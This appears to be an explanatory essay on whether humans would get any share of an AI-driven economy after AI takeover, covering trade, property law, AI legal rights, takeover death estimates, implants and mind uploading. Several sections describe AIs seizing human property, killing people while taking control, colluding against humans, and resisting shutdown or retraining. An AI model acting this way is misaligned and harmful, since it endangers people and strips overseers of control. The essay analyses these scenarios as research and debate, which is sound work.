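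If AIs cared slightly about people, that would also be a much stronger reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to live well. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, while keeping people only as uploads, or software copies, might take a trillionth or less. Housing people in a shelter while industry destroyed the oceans would take an amount somewhere in between. An AI that cared just enough to choose the option that uses the fewest resources would not leave people their homes. It would have even less reason to increase their share as its wealth grew, unless it also cared how well they lived.

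### Trade with someone who could take everything

People might get a share without the AIs' goodwill if they had something to sell. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a less productive party can still have something worth trading, but it assumes that neither side kills the other or takes its land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them.

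Suppose a town sells the AIs work worth $10 million a year to them for $8 million, so they gain $2 million a year from the trade. If the town's land would be worth $100 million a year to them, seizing it and losing the trade would leave them $98 million a year better off. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is worth about $2 billion today. Trade would protect the town only if seizing the land cost more than that.

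A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* draws on a common view in social science that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than a compromise would, if they are well informed and able to negotiate. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which people and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. Fighting would get each side 40 percent of the original resources on average, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more.

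By the same reasoning, people would get much less if the AIs were stronger. If the AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, they could expect to get about 98 percent of resources by fighting. A deal that both sides preferred to war would leave people between 1 and 2 percent. That might still be plenty, but the AIs would have reason to demand a new deal whenever they became stronger. If they were certain to win without any resources being destroyed, they would have no reason to offer anything.

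Matthew Barnett, who forecast that wages would eventually fall below subsistence, doubts that AIs could ever defeat people without any losses of their own. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to develop weapons that would let it do so with almost none. They disagree partly about how quickly AIs would gain power. If AIs gained it gradually, they could do better for a long time by compromising with people and with each other, but that would not guarantee people anything afterward.

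Whether people had anything to sell would depend partly on what the AIs were short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. People do not need those chips to live, so the AI could pay them in medicines or energy. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses some of the energy it needs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AI would do better to take the power supply and let people die. They suggest that a capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion plants, though the waste heat could become a danger.

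People could also sell land and minerals, but they could sell each piece only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people after those sales were over and human work had lost its value.

While trade with the AIs lasted, people who supplied something scarce could bargain for a high standard of living and even a part in the growth, because the AIs would pay more as their own time became more valuable. People with nothing to sell would get nothing from it directly. Research on human conflicts offers some encouragement, since a review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But those studies mostly concern groups that could do each other serious harm. Many indigenous nations in North America traded with colonists for generations and still lost their land once settlers were strong enough to take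 it.

Greenblatt suggests a more speculative possibility, that AIs might one day meet aliens who would reward them for having kept people alive. Soares finds it plausible that AIs would store scans of people's brains to sell to such aliens. People would not have to produce anything, but both ideas depend on aliens, which nobody has ever detected, and the AIs might preserve people only as recordings.

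### Property law among AIs

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Robin Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they owned in a world of much more capable robots, if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people. He compares people in that world to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, and needs the locals to respect property more than to share the retiree's values.

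Workers today could band together and take everything from the retired. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), also by Hanson, gives several reasons why they do not. The theft would be hard to organize, the victims would hear of the plan and resist, and many workers have retired friends and relatives. The thieves would also have to worry about becoming the next victims. For example, if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be killed next week.

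Even AIs that did not care about people could respect human property for fear that their own would be taken next. Suppose people own 1 percent of all wealth and a large number of AIs own the rest. If the AIs divided people's property among themselves, each would become about 1 percent richer. The theft would not be worth it to an AI if it raised that AI's chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If people owned only a billionth of all wealth, a much smaller risk would be enough to deter the AIs.

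In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, examines how well law would protect humans. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before the others find out and punish the plotters. This can work without human kindness, but only if power is spread widely. Three AIs that together had more power than everyone else could agree on a theft far more easily than millions could, and an AI stronger than all the rest combined could steal without anyone's agreement.

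A clear line between people and AIs would also weaken the protection. If every AI understood that only biological humans would be robbed, none would have much reason to fear being next. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, with one legal system for all of them. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson also recommends shared institutions and a mixed society, so that natural alliances include both people and robots.

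This is the most serious weakness in the argument, because people and AIs would be easy to tell apart. People breathe and eat, they think slowly, and the sunlight and land they need are easy to identify. Workers expect to become retirees, but no AI would expect to become a person. Grace acknowledges that compassion may explain some of the restraint that Hanson attributes to law. She suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as hated minorities, and guesses that even they usually fare better than they would without law.

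AIs might also have less reason than people to value law. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary, argues that rules are valuable because people forget things, play favorites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. AIs might not have these limitations. If they could inspect each other's code or run copies of the same system, they might also easily agree to rob people and then stop.

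Barnett expects law to last longer because AIs will develop within it. Unlike horses, they can sign contracts and get rich without overthrowing anyone. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people become economically obsolete but retire comfortably. He also expects the legal system to change greatly as AIs join it. Those changes could be dangerous even if the AIs never broke a law. Much of the tribal land lost in the United States after 1887 was lost legally, and AIs that wrote the laws could tax human property until little was left.

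If the law held, it would leave people with more than they would get from trade or from AIs that cared about them only slightly. Owners could keep their present standard of living and gain from the growth through the returns on their capital, even as their share of the total shrank. But people without property would still depend on generosity, or on a public fund or welfare payment that the AIs continued to honor.

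### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose bringing AIs into the legal system before they become too powerful. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them, much as companies can. Developers can now shut down or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has a reason to resist and little to lose by breaking the law. An AI with money could pursue some of its goals peacefully, and courts could fine it for breaking the law.

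Salib and Goldstein argue that a simple promise not to shut AIs down would be less effective than contracts, which benefit both sides, because people would have reason to break the promise as soon as they gained more by doing so. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 units of value and the victim gets nothing, while each gets 1,000 if both attack. Trading gives each side 3 units per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has gained more than it would have from a successful surprise attack.

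The model leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If each round is worth 0.1 percent less to an AI than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than a surprise attack. The gains from trade would have to grow to make up the difference. Peace also requires trust, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too.

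Salib and Goldstein expect legal rights to matter mainly for AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them easily. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. But an AI that could own property might still buy chips and influence until it no longer needed to cooperate, and its wealth could outgrow people's. Legal rights might therefore give people more time, and make it more likely that AIs inherited a legal system that included people, without ensuring that the AIs kept it.

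### Deaths before any sharing

Even AIs that would later be generous might kill many people while taking control. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to be more dangerous in this respect, because they might need to kill people to be sure of winning. Failed attempts could be deadly too, for example if a rogue AI started a pandemic. But AIs that still needed human allies might try to avoid deaths.

Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, if industrial growth did not cause human extinction. Counting all causes, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent, and expects about 35 percent of people to die if humanity survives. These estimates imply that about half of everyone now alive would die on average (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Christiano thinks a takeover would have roughly an even chance of killing billions of people.

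Christiano believes that fighting between AIs is the most likely reason people would die out after an AI takeover. If all the AIs paused for a month to protect people, they would lose almost nothing. But if robot industry doubled every year, an AI that paused alone would end up about 6 percent smaller than its rivals, which could decide a war. So even if all the AIs preferred to spare people, they might destroy the farmland and climate that people need unless they could agree to slow down together.

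AIs that care only slightly about people would be especially unlikely to protect them during such a struggle, because doing so could lead to the AIs' own destruction. Trade and law would help more if they prevented the fighting, because contracts would be hard to enforce once it started, and people who died in it would gain nothing from a later peace.

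## Joining the acceleration by enhancement or uploading

People who did not want to depend on AIs' restraint might try to become as capable as the AIs. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers listed four possible positions for people in a world with far greater intelligences: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people would have little or no contact with the AIs, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this, since it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. In inferiority, people would share a world with AIs that thought enormously faster. Chalmers doubted that this would work and feared that it would make human lives much less significant, although it might be more attractive if the AIs valued human happiness above everything else. He preferred integration, in which people would become superintelligent too.

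This is mainly an argument about status, because people could benefit from the AIs' work without matching their abilities. Integration matters more to people who want a say in what happens, or who doubt that the AIs or their owners would stay generous.

To influence AI-driven progress, people would have to keep pace with it. If an AI process ran 1,000 times faster than human thought, it would do nearly three years' worth of work at human speed while a person spent a day reviewing what it had already done.

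### Using AI as an assistant

The easiest way to keep up is to let AI do most of the work while a person directs it. This needs no surgery, and millions of people already do it. But the person's share of the work soon limits the overall speed. If a legal case takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 of them 1,000 times faster, the case still takes 10 hours and 5 minutes, so the lawyer works about ten times as fast. A fully automated rival finishes in six minutes. Making the lawyer's AI faster could save only another five minutes.

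People also add less as AI improves. Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, partly because people overruled it at the wrong times.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wants developers to build tools that make people more capable instead of machines that imitate them, which he thinks could concentrate wealth and power. *Disbelieve?* (dw2, 2024) replies that machines would probably do most of the new jobs better too. Keeping people involved would then mean refusing some improvements, and customers would get more expensive or worse services, including health care. A society might reasonably accept this for tasks such as judging criminal cases, but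 it would give up some speed to keep people in charge.

### Brain implants

A brain implant could connect a person to a computer more directly. Electrodes pick up the activity of neurons, and software turns it into commands. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. It lets him move a cursor by thinking. In *The Merge*, Vance presents him as an early example of what people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge", the joining of human and artificial intelligence.

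So far, implants have mostly restored abilities that other people already have. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies, and in November 2026 the company said US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that could support an application to sell the device. Patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes people, may be eligible. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) notes that the implant is still experimental and does not restore movement or natural speech. Other implants turn attempted speech into words. Two California teams reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, and *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes speeds approaching natural conversation, about 150 words a minute.

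A healthy person would gain much less. In Neuralink's cursor test, Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), while the company's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing video games. If that is right, a faster connection would help little, because people would still think at the same speed.

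Future implants might add memory or even artificial brain tissue, but nobody has come close to building such an implant. Even with one, the rest of the brain would still be slow. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles in the same time. Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who wanted to match the speed of machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

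### Running a mind as software

In the most widely discussed kind of uploading, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, image every connection between its neurons and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. The scan would destroy the brain. A successful upload could be copied and backed up, would not age, and might run faster than a living person.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest complete brain map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains about 166,700 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of another fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* calls the simulated fly the first digital animal, but Nexithon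 Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that it cannot form memories.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or timing. In a 2024 simulation, researchers gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of all connections with a single number, found by trial and error. This worked for some simple behavior because fly brains are much alike and their wiring determines much of what flies do. Human brains depend far more on learning, so the fly results are weak evidence about whether a similar model could reproduce a particular person.

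Forecasts about brain simulation have been wrong before. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists mapped them in 1986. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

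AGI could considerably shorten the time needed to develop human uploading. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human upload would still take at least six months after AGI arrived, and probably more than a year. AI could trace neurons in brain images almost for free, but the chemistry takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. Scanning one person's brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

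The essay also estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 of the AI chips that were standard in 2023, costing $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. It could run at most about five times as fast as a person. The model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the chips have to finish each update before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update, and the calculations alone take about 11. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, less time than a signal takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

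These are rough estimates, some made with an AI's help, and purpose-built chips might do much better. But ordinary AI would benefit from better chips too. In the time an upload running at five times human speed experienced one day, the AI process running at 1,000 times human speed would do 200 days of work. An upload would also inherit the brain's inefficiencies, such as the many neurons that control a body it no longer has. Uploads would probably never be the cheapest way to get work done.

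That would not matter to a rich person who wanted to be uploaded for its own sake. A delay of a few years would also not matter much to someone who wanted a longer life, but it would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to influence how AIs were built or who controlled them, because most of those decisions might already have been made.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes the opposite order, in which cheap uploads arrive before any other kind of AGI. Hanson calls these uploads ems, short for emulations. As in his earlier wage model, workers who can be copied earn little more than it costs to run them, which for ems means mainly the cost of computers, energy and cooling. Suppose running an em costs $2,000 a year and its work is worth $50,000. Each new copy brings in a profit of $48,000 a year, so companies keep making copies until competition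 has pushed pay down to about $2,000.

Most ems in the book are copies of fewer than 1,000 unusually productive people, and they typically run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. The economy doubles every month, and most unmodified people live on their investments in it.

In this scenario, the ems take part in the acceleration, but the retired humans get most of the benefit. Almost nobody alive at the start would take part, since few employers would want a copy of an average worker. Those who were copied would earn only a bare living from their work, and could become rich only by owning property.

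Hanson describes ordinary humans in his scenario as marginalized. Bryan Caplan objected in a 2016 review for Econlib that if subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of today's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, however few of them sat on company boards. He argued that humans in Hanson's scenario would be outnumbered but extremely rich, and apparently still in charge. At Bet On It, Caplan summarizes this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected people to keep getting richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep them poor.

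Caplan is right that this is a good outcome for biological humans who own something. Whether it is good overall depends on whether ems are conscious. If they feel nothing, their low pay harms nobody, but if they feel as people do, nearly everyone in this economy is a poor worker. Hanson replies that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and could have excellent entertainment. Caplan answers that because ems could not quit, their owners might threaten them with pain to make them work harder, as slave-labor systems have done.

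Caplan also doubts that the rich humans would be safe. He supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. If 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. This treats each generation's risk as independent, although 100 peaceful generations might equally be evidence that the law was stable. Caplan expects employers to copy only docile people, who would pose no serious threat. Still, the calculation shows how a promise that seems secure to fast-running ems could be broken within a human lifetime. Even at 0.01 percent per generation, the risk would be about 1 percent a year, or a third over 40 years.

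### Would the upload be the same person?

Uploading benefits a person only if the upload is conscious and is still that person. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers, like other functionalists, thinks consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so that the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would have to vanish with the replacement of a single neuron, or fade while the person kept sincerely saying that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. The argument is strong if chips can copy everything a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

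A conscious upload could still be someone else. There are three main positions on what makes a person the same over time:

- On the biological view, a person survives only as long as their brain or body does, so destructive uploading is death.
- On the psychological view, survival depends on continuing memories, beliefs and character, so an accurate upload could be the same person.
- On the closest-continuer view, a person survives as whoever is most closely connected to them later. An upload would be that person if the brain was destroyed, but not if the original was still alive.

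Suppose a scanner leaves Dave's brain unharmed and creates a digital copy. The Dave who walks out of the clinic gains nothing from the copy's new abilities, and most people would say that he, not the copy, still owns his house. If the copy is not Dave, it is hard to see how killing the original would make it Dave. But if chips replaced 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, there would be no obvious month in which he died. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but unsure about destructive scanning. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that he helped run, 54 percent leaned toward calling uploading death and 27 percent toward calling it survival.

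Gradually replacing neurons seems to be the safest method, but it is also the furthest away. Replacing all 86 billion in a year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second in a living brain, and no existing device can replace even one in this way. Early uploads would probably come from destructive scans and could contain mistakes. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, small errors in how simulated neurons learn could change a personality much as long-term drug use does, or leave the upload effectively drunk or insane.

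Even a perfect upload would have to change a great deal to think as well as a superintelligence. People survive large changes. An adult remembers almost nothing from the age of three and thinks far better than she did then, yet people regard her as the same person. But she changed over many years and kept much the same temperament and relationships. An upload that replaced most of its memories, tastes and ways of reasoning within a week might not count as the same person even on the psychological view. The more a person changed to keep pace, the less certain it would be that they were the one who benefited.

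### Consent and people who decline

The first people to try uploading could not know whether they would survive it. Someone with a week to live might reasonably accept that risk, while a healthy 30-year-old would have good reason to wait for a safer method. Consent is harder to judge for copies. If a woman agrees to let a company run 1,000 copies of her, each copy will remember agreeing, but she will not have to do any of the work. A copy that changed its mind would need a legal right to stop and some way to pay for its own computing afterward.

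People could also feel forced to accept changes they did not want. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses autonomy, privacy and inequality among the problems that enhancement implants raise. If most surgeons had implants that made them safer, hospitals might stop hiring those who refused. An employer or government that could read an implant's signals would also know things that workers can now keep to themselves. People with another income could refuse an implant more freely, because they could still pay the rent.

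The Amish, Christian communities in North America that limit their use of modern technology, show that a group can decline much of what its neighbors accept and still do well. They number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. But they depend on outsiders' tolerance and laws. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, which most other parents could not do. They also have to compete for land, and farms around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, have become so expensive that many young Amish families have moved away or given up farming.
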